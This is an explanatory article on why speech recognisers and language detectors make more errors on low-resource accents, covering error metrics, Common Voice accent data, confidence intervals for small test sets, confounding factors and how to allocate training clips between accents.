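# Accuracy gaps between high-resource and low-resource accents in speech models trained on small samples, and what they mean for fairness

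## Speech models, accents and training data

A speech recogniser is a model that converts speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation software and caption services all use automatic speech recognition (ASR). A speech classifier has the simpler task of assigning a label to a recording, such as the speaker's language. Developers train both kinds of model on recordings paired with the correct text or label, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match.

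What a speech model learns depends a good deal on whose speech is in its training data. An accent is a group's shared way of pronouncing a language, and everyone has one. Public collections of English speech contain hundreds of hours from speakers with a few accents and less than an hour from speakers with others. Models usually make more errors on accents with less recorded speech. The accent gap is the difference in a model's error or accuracy between two accents.

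### From a recording to text or a label

A microphone records speech as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second. At 48,000 measurements a second, five seconds of speech produces 240,000 numbers. A vowel is a pattern across thousands of these numbers, and the pattern changes with the speaker, the room and the accent.

The encoder turns this sound into a form that the rest of the model can use. In Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, the encoder outputs a list of numbers for every fiftieth of a second, and each list reflects both that instant and the sound around it. The small version of Whisper uses 768 numbers per list. A second part, the decoder, then produces the text piece by piece from the encoder's lists and the text so far. Whisper's decoder starts from a language marker, which affects everything it produces afterwards. If the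 marker is for Malay, the output will be Malay or something like it, even if the speaker was speaking English.

Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, asked people in Singapore to play a hotel guest phoning the front desk. When one of them spoke ordinary English, Whisper returned thirteen words of Malay or Indonesian.

A speech classifier can use the same encoder without the decoder. In the design that Feng and colleagues study, the program averages the encoder's lists over the whole clip into one list of fixed length, then passes it to a detection head, which is a small trained classifier. The ordinary neural version of the head has a layer of 256 units that replaces negative values with zero, followed by a layer that gives each language a score. During training, the program switches off random units so that the head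 doesn't rely on only a few of them. The language with the highest score becomes the label. On Whisper-Small, this head has roughly 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 240 million in the full recogniser. The program can then give the label to the decoder as its language marker, in which case a wrong label causes errors in the transcript.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers can't strip the accent from a recording before using it. An editor can delete a word from a text, but speech carries the words, the speaker's identity and the accent together in one continuous signal. Crude attempts to remove one of these tend to damage the others.

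### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A few hours of speech are not enough to train an encoder of this size, so developers begin with pretraining, a very large first round of training that does not tie the model to a single use. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues say this approach has been dominant since 2021, and they put Whisper's training set at 680,000 hours, or about 78 years of continuous sound. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for the task.

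In a typical case, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter version of MMS, Meta's multilingual speech model, mostly on 5 to 20 hours of speech (*Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*). The pretrained encoder already separates speech from background noise and one speech sound from another, so the model only has to learn what is specific to the task from the new data. A model trained from scratch would have to learn those distinctions too from the same few hours.

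Training three hundred million parameters on a few hundred clips risks overfitting. The model can fit incidental details, such as one speaker's voice or the hum of one microphone, and a model that does so will score well on its training clips and badly on new speakers. Feng and colleagues cite this risk, along with the computation required, as a reason to leave the encoder unchanged and train only the detection head. This limits overfitting, but it also leaves any imbalance between accents in the pretrained encoder, and no head can recover a distinction that the encoder has lost.

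### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other, and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

If a speaker says "the guest in room nine wants two clean towels" and the recogniser returns "guest in room nine wants to clean the towels", it has made three errors. It has dropped the opening "the" (a deletion), replaced "two" with "to" (a substitution) and added "the" before "towels" (an insertion). Three errors in a nine-word sentence give a word error rate (WER) of 33%. WER counts the three errors equally, although the deletion is harmless and the other two turn a request for clean towels into a statement that the guest wants to clean them.

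The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation applied to characters, so it penalizes near misses less. In the hotel exercise, Feng and colleagues found "Both hot and cold settings" transcribed as "Both hood and coat setting". Three of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 60%. Counted in characters, including spaces, there are five errors in 26, or 19%. CER also suits Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Yong and colleagues report only CER, having found that the two measures were closely correlated in their tests (0.92). But the two measures are on different scales, so a CER from one experiment can't be compared directly with a WER from another.

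WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited. If the Singaporean guest had spoken only five words, Whisper's thirteen would count as five substitutions and eight insertions, or 260%. Some transcripts therefore score worse than an empty one, which gets exactly 100% because every word is a deletion. Whisper-Small averaged 139.37% on Feng and colleagues' test in five languages when it relied on its own language detection. They attribute most of the excess to decoding in the wrong language, which seems right because a few misrecognised vowels would not produce such a high rate.

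Researchers normally standardise both texts before counting errors, as Metzger and colleagues did, so that formatting differences are not counted as recognition errors. For a speech classifier, accuracy is the share of clips given the right label. Comparing two accents fairly requires further steps, such as calculating confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with a limited test.

### What counts as an accent

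Linguists use "accent" to mean pronunciation, including rhythm and intonation, and "dialect" to mean a variety of a language that also differs in vocabulary and grammar. In *Everyone has an accent*, Markl and Lai (2023) explain this usage and object to the phrase "accented speech" because it implies that some people speak without an accent. People described as having "no accent" usually speak the standard variety.

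Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, read 22 papers from 2022 on speech technology and accent, none of which defined accent or dialect. Ten papers sorted speakers by nationality or region, eight by whether they were "native", four by first language and two by race. Some used more than one of these schemes.

Feng and colleagues count Min Dong, the speech of the Fuzhou area, among their "accents" of Chinese, although a Mandarin speaker who has never learned Min Dong will not understand it. A high error rate on Min Dong reflects different words and grammar as well as different sounds. Collections of read speech come much closer to isolating accent, because word choice has little effect when everyone reads sentences from the same English pool.

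Accents also differ in origin. A first-language regional accent is the one a person grows up with, such as a Glasgow or Mexico City accent. A second-language accent carries over sound patterns from a language the person learned earlier. Yong and colleagues tested both kinds, but in different languages. Their English models were trained mainly on American speakers and tested on people whose first language was Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese. Their Spanish and Mandarin models were tested on speakers from other regions. A difference between their English and Spanish results may therefore come from the type of accent rather than the language.

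Neither category is uniform. Markl and Lai point out that second-language speakers who share a first language vary widely, depending partly on where and how they learned the second. A label like "Indian English" covers both people who grew up speaking English and people with various first languages who learned it at school.

### Low-resource accents in a high-resource language

A low-resource accent has little recorded and labelled speech available for training. The term "low-resource" more often describes whole languages, but most accents of English are low-resource even though English itself is a high-resource language.

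Common Voice, a public collection run by Mozilla in which volunteers read short sentences aloud, is a good example. The English part of the March 2026 release contains about 3,766 hours from nearly 100,000 speakers (Mozilla Common Voice, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, 2026). Here are some of its accent labels, with hours estimated from the average clip length of 5.27 seconds.

| Accent label | Clips | Speakers | Hours (approx.) |
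|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 572,552 | 10,918 | 838 |
| England | 203,338 | 3,419 | 297 |
| Scottish | 68,091 | 267 | 100 |
| Irish | 11,204 | 266 | 16 |
| Malaysian | 4,235 | 154 | 6 |
| Welsh | 3,032 | 119 | 4 |
| South Atlantic | 332 | 9 | 0.5 |

A developer who drew 1,000 clips at random would get about 222 with the United States label and one with the Welsh label. The number of clips also doesn't rise consistently with the number of speakers. Scottish and Irish English have almost the same number of speakers, but the Scottish volunteers recorded six times as much, and both quantities affect models. Mozilla Common Voice's Spanish datasheet shows a similar mismatch, with 5% of speakers accounting for the 52% of clips that have the Mexican label.

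A speech model's accuracy on an accent depends on more than the amount of training data for that accent. Feng and colleagues report that Whisper-Small identified Midwestern American speech as English every time, Welsh-accented English 91.8% of the time and Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time, although Common Voice has fewer Welsh-accented English clips than Malaysian-accented ones. Common Voice is not a record of Whisper's training data, so these counts are only a rough guide. Similarity to a well-recorded accent probably also helps, and Welsh English is similar to the well-recorded accents of England.

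The accent labels need some caution because volunteers supply them and many leave them out. The accent rows of the English datasheet cover at most 58% of clips and 23% of speakers. In *Mind the data gap(s)*, Markl (2022) found that 51% of recordings in an earlier release had no label, and most of the labelled speech was American or English. Markl suggests several causes, including unequal access to technology and some speakers' belief that their English isn't "good" English. Some communities may not want their voices in such a collection.

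Until 2022, Common Voice volunteers chose an accent from a list; since then, they have also been able to describe their own. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, reduced 14,822 accent entries to 164 distinct accents, only 16 of which came from the original list. People had written "Midwestern United States" in about ten different ways. One entry read "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP is Received Pronunciation, the traditional upper-class accent of England), and others wrote "sultry" and "sassy". Nobody checks the descriptions against the recordings. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a trained linguist tidied the speakers' own descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example. Even after this, the corpus documentation stresses that the labels are not definitive.

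This is why figures for the same collection can differ widely. Yong and colleagues report that nearly 70% of the training data in GLOBE, a dataset derived from Common Voice, is labelled "United States English" and around 25% "England English". In the Common Voice datasheet, the shares are 22% and 8%. Part of the difference arises because the datasheet's total includes unlabelled clips. GLOBE has none, because Wang, Song and Jha (2024), in *GLOBE*, trained a model to predict the missing accent labels and filled them in.

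Wang and colleagues also filtered the recordings. In one step, they ran every clip through Whisper and discarded those whose transcript differed from the written sentence by more than one word. They wanted to remove misreadings, and the filter presumably does that, but it must also remove correctly read clips in accents that Whisper transcribes badly, which would further raise the American share. They don't report how many clips each accent lost, so the size of this effect is unknown.

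### How small is a small sample

"Small" here refers to the labelled speech that developers use after pretraining. For speech classifiers, it means tens to thousands of clips. Feng and colleagues trained English–Chinese language detectors on 100 to 10,000 clips per language, divided equally among five accents. Each accent therefore contributed 20 to 2,000 clips, or from under two minutes to about three hours of speech at Common Voice's average clip length. For speech recognisers, which have to learn the words as well as a label, "small" means up to about 20 hours.

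When an accent has little training data, its test set is small too. *CommonAccent* (2023), a recipe for building accent classifiers from Common Voice, splits the clips for any accent with fewer than 300 so that 60% go to training and 20% to the final test. An accent with 200 clips has 40 for the test, so one clip changes its measured accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

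## Measuring the accuracy gap between two accents

The accuracy gap between two accents can be measured as the difference between their error rates or as the ratio of one to the other, and the two measures can rank recognisers differently. For example, if recogniser A has a word error rate (WER) of 20% on one accent and 30% on another, and recogniser B has 4% and 9% on the same accents, A has the larger difference (10 percentage points against 5) but B has the larger ratio (2.25 against 1.5). With either measure, researchers need enough speakers, and recordings that differ in little besides accent.

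### Four measures of a gap

| Measure | Calculation | Recogniser A (20%, 30%) | Recogniser B (4%, 9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | highest error − lowest error | 10 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of worst to best | highest error ÷ lowest error | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Worst-group error | highest error | 30% | 9% |
| Mean deviation | average distance of the accents from their mean | 5 points | 2.5 points |

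Model A is 80% accurate for the first accent and 70% for the second, while model B is 96% and 91% accurate. In a 20-word request, A makes on average two more errors for a speaker of the second accent than for a speaker of the first, and B makes one more. The absolute difference in error rates tracks the extra corrections a speaker has to make. The ratio of error rates, 1.5 for A and 2.25 for B, shows how unevenly the errors fall and doesn't change if every error rate is halved. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) prefers the ratio for this reason. However, the ratio can exaggerate the gap when error rates are low. For example, error rates of 0.5% and 1.5% give a ratio of 3 for a difference of one word in a hundred. A ratio of accuracies would reverse the ranking of the two models, giving 1.14 for A and 1.05 for B, so it matters which ratio a paper reports.

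If two accents have error rates of 60% and 62%, the gap is small by either measure, but the recogniser is of little use to speakers of either accent. Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap does not imply fairness when performance is poor for every group. The worst-group error is a simple check for such poor performance. The mean deviation is mainly useful with three or more accents, since with two it is always half the difference between them. If five accents have error rates of 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%, the largest difference is 20 points and the mean deviation is 6.4 points. If a second accent's error rate rises to 30%, the largest difference stays at 20 points but the mean deviation rises to 9.6.

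Absolute and relative gaps can also move in opposite directions in real tests. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on voice commands from people in three US income groups. One model, trained on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, had WERs from 7.0% for the highest-income group to 10.1% for the middle one. A larger model, trained on over two million hours, had WERs from 3.1% to 5.0%. The gap between the best and worst groups was smaller with the larger model in absolute terms, at 1.9 points instead of 3.1, but larger as a share of the worst group's WER, at 38% instead of 31%. All three groups had fewer errors with the larger model, but the lowest-income group had the smallest proportional improvement.

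The choice of reference group can matter as much as the formula. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) compares measures on five Dutch recognisers, using five groups of speakers: native children, native teenagers, older adults, non-native teenagers and non-native adults. In one experiment, the researchers added copies of the training recordings with altered speed and spectrum. On speech addressed to a machine, this lowered the WER for all five groups, from 38.6% to 26.4% for native teenagers and from 59.4% to 54.4% for non-native adults. Whether the gap shrank depended on the reference group. Relative to the native teenagers, who had the lowest WER, the other groups' average gap rose from 13.2 to 18.7 points, because the teenagers improved more than the other groups did on average. Relative to the standard adult speakers that the model was trained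 on, the average gap fell from 25.5 to 21.5 points, because most groups moved closer to those adults.

Measuring the gap against standard speakers can also make a poor recogniser look fair. Whisper-Small without Dutch fine-tuning had an average gap of only 1.6 points on this test, because its WER on the standard speakers was 54.1%.

Patel and colleagues recommend breaking down error rates by group and type of speech, and reporting the median and standard deviation. For the gap, they recommend a relative measure with the lowest-WER group as the reference. They also suggest asking users, because there is no ground truth for bias. The lowest-WER reference works even when only the developer knows what the training data contained. But the reference accent can differ between models, and in a small test an accent may have the lowest WER by chance. If a paper prints the error rate for every accent,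 readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Averages over clips, speakers and accents

An overall accuracy figure depends on how much weight each accent gets. Feng and colleagues tested language detection on 1,860 clips in ten accents of English and Chinese. Whisper-Small's default detector was right on 1,378 of them, or 74.1%, but the average of the ten accents' accuracies is 70.8%. Most of the difference comes from Min Dong, which makes up 4% of the clips but 10% of the accent average. The detector was right on only 7 of its 71 clips. The "total" accuracy in their results is the accent average, although it appears beside the count for all clips. For their own detector, the printed total is 96.95%, but the counts give 98.0% over all clips and 97.4% averaged over accents.

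The pooled figure describes this particular set of clips, and the accent average gives every accent equal weight. To predict the errors a product's users will experience, a developer would have to weight each accent by its share of those users.

The error rate for a single accent also depends on how its speakers are weighted. Suppose one volunteer recorded 110 clips and the model gets 5% of them wrong, while nine other volunteers recorded 10 clips each and it gets 25% of those wrong. The error rate is 14% over all clips, but 23% for the average speaker. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging within each speaker first and then across speakers, so that a prolific volunteer doesn't dominate the group's result. WER also depends on whether errors are pooled across clips or averaged clip by clip. If a recogniser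 gets a one-word clip wrong and a nine-word clip right, the pooled WER is 10%, because one word in ten is wrong, but the average of the two clips' error rates is 50%.

### Confidence intervals for small test sets

Feng and colleagues' own detector was right on 63 of the 71 Min Dong clips, or 88.7%. Another 71 clips would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. For results that are simply right or wrong, the Wilson interval works well even with few clips. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, it follows from a single condition:

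(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of clips, p is a possible value of the true accuracy, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every p that meets the condition, which is about 79% to 94%. The lower limit is about 79% because the observed 88.7% is 1.96 standard errors above a true accuracy of 79.3%. The standard error, which measures the typical chance variation in such a test, would be 4.8 points at that accuracy.

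A common shortcut, the Wald interval, replaces p with p̂ on the right-hand side. Here it gives 81% to 96%, which is not far off. But if the detector had classified all 71 clips correctly, the Wald interval would have run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the detector was certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval would have run from 95% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculated how often each kind of interval contains the true value. The Wald interval did so less than 95% of the time across the range of accuracies. The Wilson interval's rate was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its worst was 89%, with only 11 observations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data.

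The gap between two accents is less certain than the accuracy on either. The same detector was right on 208 of 216 clips (96.3%) in Pu-Xian, another Chinese variety. The gap is 7.6 points, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of about 1 to 17 points. This is reasonable evidence that a gap exists, but its size remains poorly known.

Comparing many accents can also produce large gaps by chance. If ten accents each had a true accuracy of exactly 90% and 40 test clips, the best and worst results would differ by about 15 points on average. With 1,000 clips each, they would differ by about 3 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of spread between groups are too high on average for this reason, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they show that the excess is exactly the average of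 the groups' sampling variances, so researchers can subtract it. On a standard income-prediction dataset, apparently significant disparities between groups were no longer significant after their full correction. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out small groups, but in speech tests those are often the low-resource accents.

### Clips that share a speaker

The intervals so far treat every clip as independent. But a recogniser that has trouble with one clip from a speaker will often have trouble with the next, because the voice and usually the microphone are the same. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if clips from one speaker are no more alike than clips from different speakers, and 1 if all of a speaker's clips give the same result. With m clips per speaker, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

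design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten speakers with 20 clips each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 200 clips carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. Recording more clips from the same ten people hardly helps, because at this correlation their clips can never carry more information than 50 independent ones. Two clips from each of a hundred speakers would be equivalent to about 167 independent clips.

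*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) adjusts the Wilson interval for clustering, estimating ρ from the variation within and between clusters. If the 71 Min Dong clips came from seven speakers and ρ were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 25 independent clips, and the interval would widen from 79–94% to 71–96%.

For word error rates, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw clips at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. They calculate the result for many such samples and keep the middle 95%. Drawing single clips breaks the link between clips from the same speaker, so Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, draw whole blocks of related clips instead. Applied to an accent gap, with speakers as the blocks, the method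 works like this:

1. Draw speakers of the first accent at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Keep all the clips from each speaker drawn.
2. Do the same for the second accent.
3. Calculate the gap between the two samples.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval.

Liu and Peng checked the method by simulating a comparison of two recognisers on 3,000 clips, in blocks of 30 with a within-block correlation of 0.2. The 95% intervals from the clip-by-clip bootstrap contained the true difference only 54.4% of the time, while those from the block bootstrap contained it 94.7% of the time. The block intervals were also about 2.6 times as wide, as the formula predicts for a design effect of 6.8, whose square root is 2.6.

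Resampling by speaker needs a fair number of speakers, because with only four or five, every new sample repeats the same few people. It can also be hard to decide which clips to group together, because clips on the same topic can have correlated errors even when the speakers are different (Liu and Peng, 2022, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*).

The main alternative is a regression with a term for each speaker. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, model the number of errors in each clip:

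log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors

In an accent study, the group would be the accent. The speaker effects come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the regression estimates its width. If speakers of the same accent vary a lot, it takes more of them to attribute a difference to the accent. The error counts follow a Poisson distribution, which, like WER, has no upper limit.

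In one simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same true error rate, with 100 speakers and 5,000 clips in each. When speakers varied widely, the clip-by-clip bootstrap falsely detected a difference in 42.6% of trials, compared with 5.2% for the regression. They then compared male and female speakers on two test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The bootstrap showed significantly fewer errors for men on one set (a male-to-female ratio of 0.86) and significantly more on the other (1.34). With 40 speakers in one set and 33 in the other, neither difference was significant in the regression.

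How many speakers would be enough? Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number needed in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ δ²

In this formula, δ is the gap to detect, σ is the standard deviation between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the chosen significance level and the chance of detecting a real gap. For a 10-point gap, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, the paper reports that about 35 speakers per group are needed. That figure is for a two-sided test, but the one-sided test named in the paper would need 28. A 5-point gap requires four times as many speakers. With only nine speakers per accent, the number Common Voice has under its South Atlantic label, a comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

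### Differences other than accent

A precisely measured gap may still have a cause other than accent. In another of Liu and colleagues' simulations, two groups again had the same underlying error rate, but a nuisance factor, such as background noise, raised errors by 11% wherever it was present. When it affected 90% of one group's clips and 10% of the other's, the bootstrap produced a false gap in 83.3% of trials. Adding the factor to the regression reduced this to 5.1%. This correction requires a record of which clips the factor affects.

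Recording conditions may explain part of the accuracy gap between two accents. According to Lin and colleagues, recordings of marginalised speakers come disproportionately from echoing rooms and low-quality equipment. Whether to adjust for this depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. Herron and colleagues point out that some groups are more likely to use speech recognition in noisy places or with poor equipment. Adjusting for noise gives a better estimate of the effect of accent but may understate the errors those speakers face in practice.

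Topic affects error rates because some words are harder to recognise than others. Researchers can check whether two sets of sentences are equally predictable by measuring their perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the words better. They can also include the content of each sentence in the regression. When Liu and colleagues did this for LibriSpeech, the male-to-female error ratio moved from 0.88 to 1.01 on one test set and from 1.28 to 1.19 on the other. Some of the apparent gender difference may therefore have come from the books people were reading, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

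Speaking style can greatly affect word error rate (WER). In Patel and colleagues' tests, one recogniser had a WER of 21.5% when native Dutch teenagers read aloud and 38.6% when they talked to a machine. Comparing one accent's read speech with another's spontaneous speech could therefore show a 17-point gap even if accent had no effect.

The reference transcripts can create a gap too. If a transcriber corrects a speaker's grammar or leaves out repeated words, a recogniser that transcribes the speech exactly will be scored as making errors. Lin and colleagues say that such transcription rules raise error rates more for some groups than others. The problem is easiest to see in models that transcribe individual speech sounds. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two of these models against references that a program had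 generated from the written words. Such references tend to assume a standard pronunciation, so correctly transcribing an accent can count as an error. When the researchers stopped counting substitutions between similar sounds, the excess error for Latino speakers of English fell from 5.7 to 3.7 points under one model and from 6.3 to 3.4 under the other. The references may not explain the whole reduction, because the lenient scoring also ignores some real mistakes. The remaining excess suggests that the models were less accurate for these speakers.

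### Shared prompts and the Fair-Speech dataset

Asking everyone to read the same sentences removes differences in topic, vocabulary and grammar, but differences in microphone, room, age and health remain. It also hides part of the gap two groups experience if they normally use different words and grammar, so Herron and colleagues recommend controlling the text only when the aim is to isolate the sound of the voice.

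Veliche and colleagues at Meta built the Fair-Speech dataset by paying 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands on mobile devices. The prompts covered seven kinds of task, including music, calling and messaging. Participants answered in their own words when asked, for example, how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. Veliche and colleagues chose this method because reading aloud sounds less natural and readers may mispronounce unfamiliar names. The prompts limit differences in topic, but the wording still varies. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* describes the participants as all reading the same sentences, and concludes that any difference in WER must come from the sound or the model. The dataset doesn't support that conclusion, because differences in wording could also affect WER.

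The transcripts are verbatim, including repeated and colloquial words. Several annotators worked on each recording until three agreed, and linguists settled the 10% of recordings where they could not agree. In a final check of 200 transcripts, an expert found a word error rate of 1.47%. This is low but not negligible, because the best recognisers in the study had error rates of 3% to 5% for most groups.

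The participants' phones and surroundings varied, so *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tested whether noise explained the differences between ethnic groups by estimating each clip's noise level and removing its effect. The ethnicity effect remained in all 34 model configurations, and the ratio of worst to best group grew by 15% on average. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, though echo and distortion could still contribute.

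The mix of speakers is harder to deal with. Veliche and colleagues found that men had higher error rates than women under all four recognisers they tested. But Black speakers had the highest error rate under three of the four, and most of their recordings came from men. Herron and colleagues object that the study did not separate gender from ethnicity, so some of the apparent gender gap is probably an ethnicity gap.

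The Fair-Speech dataset has no accent labels, only proxies such as ethnicity and first language. One recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 4.66% for people whose first language was English and 4.71% for everyone else. A regression that included speaker terms reversed the order, estimating 18% fewer errors for people with other first languages. The two methods can disagree because the regression compares typical speakers, while a few people with very high error rates can dominate an overall WER.

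Neither result matches the usual pattern. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that errors generally increased with linguistic distance, a measure of how far a speaker's first language is from English. Fair-Speech was the only dataset in which they decreased. The paper suggests that speakers within each first-language group also vary a lot socially and linguistically. Someone who grew up in Chicago may have spoken Spanish at home as a small child but sound like their neighbours, while the English-first group includes speakers of many regional and ethnic varieties of American English.

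## How errors depend on the number of clips and speakers

A model's error rate on an accent usually falls as developers add training clips, steeply at first and then more slowly. Clips in that accent tend to help most, but clips in other accents can help too, because speakers of the same language share most of its words and many of its sounds. The number of speakers matters separately from the number of clips. In one experiment, five hours of speech from fifteen people gave a lower error rate on new accents than forty hours from one person.

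### A formula for each group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training set:

error of group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

For speech, the groups would be accents and the examples would be clips, so n_g is the number of training clips in accent g and n is the total across all accents. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training the same kind of model on many mixtures of data. Here σ² is only a scale factor, unrelated to variation between speakers.

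The own-data term, σ² × n_g^(−p), is the part of the error that only the group's own clips reduce. For example, a recogniser needs some Scottish speech to learn Scottish vowels. If developers trained a separate model for each accent on that accent's clips alone, τ would be zero and only the own-data term would shrink as they added clips.

The shared-data term, τ² × n^(−q), falls with every added clip, whoever recorded it. It probably covers errors related to ordinary vocabulary and the sound of cheap microphones. If accent made no difference to the task, σ would be zero and the error would depend only on the total number of clips.

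The constant δ is the error that more data will not remove, for example because a word is inaudible or because a frozen encoder has lost the distinction the task needs. It can differ between accents, in which case more data will never completely close the gap.

The exponents p and q determine how fast the returns diminish. Halving the own-data term takes four times as many clips when p = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when p = 0.1.

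The formula follows from theory in a simple case. Suppose a linear model predicts a number for two groups, using the same slopes for both but a different baseline for each. Its expected squared error for a group is the unavoidable noise plus the error from estimating the baseline and the slopes. The baseline part is proportional to 1 ÷ n_g, because only that group's examples help to estimate its baseline. The slope part is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n, since the slopes are estimated from both groups' examples.

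Now take two accents, A with 95% of the clips and B with 5%, and set σ² = τ² = 2, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both. With 10,000 clips in total, the errors are:

A: 2 ÷ √9,500 + 2 ÷ √10,000 + 0.05 = 0.021 + 0.020 + 0.05 ≈ 9%

B: 2 ÷ √500 + 2 ÷ √10,000 + 0.05 = 0.089 + 0.020 + 0.05 ≈ 16%

Here are the results for the same 95/5 split at three sizes.

| Total clips | Error on A | Error on B | Difference | Ratio |
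|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.8% | 39.6% | 21.8 points | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 15.9% | 6.9 points | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 8.5% | 2.2 points | 1.3 |

The split never changes, but the gap is ten times as large with 1,000 clips as with 100,000. The shared-data term and δ are the same for both accents, so they cancel out of the difference, which leaves

gap = σ² × n^(−p) × (0.05^(−p) − 0.95^(−p))

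With p = 0.5, cutting the data to a tenth makes the gap √10 (about 3.2) times as large. Five percent of 1,000 clips is only 50, where the error curve is still very steep.

### The share that minimises average error

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 clips and wants the lowest average error over all users, 5% of whom have accent B. Under the formula, the best share of clips from B is about 12%, more than twice B's share of users.

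The derivation is short. Write γ for an accent's share of users and α for its share of the training set. The total is fixed, so the shared-data terms and δ don't depend on the allocation, and the developer only has to minimise the sum of γ × σ² × (αn)^(−p) over the two accents. At the minimum, swapping a clip in one accent for a clip in the other brings no further gain. Setting the two marginal gains equal gives

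γ_A × σ_A² ÷ α_A^(p+1) = γ_B × σ_B² ÷ α_B^(p+1)

and therefore each accent's α is proportional to (γ × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). In the example, σ² is the same for both and 1/(p+1) is 2/3. Since 0.05^(2/3) = 0.136 and 0.95^(2/3) = 0.966, the share for B is 0.136 ÷ (0.136 + 0.966), or 12.3%.

The reason is diminishing returns. At the 95/5 split, one more clip in B lowers the error on B about 83 times as much as one more clip in A lowers the error on A. A has 19 times as many speakers as B, so the extra B clip lowers the average error over four times as much as the extra A clip.

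| Share of clips from B (of 1,000) | Error on A | Error on B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.8% | 39.6% | 18.9% |
| 12.3% | 18.1% | 29.3% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 20.3% |

Replacing 73 of A's clips with B's lowers B's error by ten points and raises A's by 0.3 points, while the average hardly changes. An equal split closes the gap but raises A's error by 2.5 points compared with the 95/5 split, so the choice between giving B 12% or 50% of the clips depends on how much the developer cares about the gap. Even a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to keep B's share at 5%.

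Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if σ² is the same for every group, any group that makes up no more than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the data. The best share depends on σ² but not on the size of the training set. If B's σ² were four times A's, the best share for B would rise to 26%, and if it were less than about a quarter of A's, the best share would drop below 5%.

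In their experiments, as in the table, the average error changed little over a wide middle range of allocations, while the errors of the individual groups changed considerably. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a related result using a simplified mathematical model of four subgroups, each with equal weight in the test. An equal split gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the more than 100,000 allocations they tried gave at least 91.8%, including some far from equal. In their experiments on images and text, several allocations also did about as well as an equal one. If speech behaves similarly, a developer can often improve accuracy on a low-resource accent with little loss of average accuracy. Changing the weights of clips already in the training set is cheaper than recording new ones, but Rolf and colleagues found that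 it helped less than a good allocation.

### How well the formula fits real data

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, none of which contained speech: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online students and census records. The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the estimates of the constants were unstable because quite different combinations fit the same results about equally well. The estimate of δ was 0.41 for reviews of history books, but practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72, for reviews of fantasy books.

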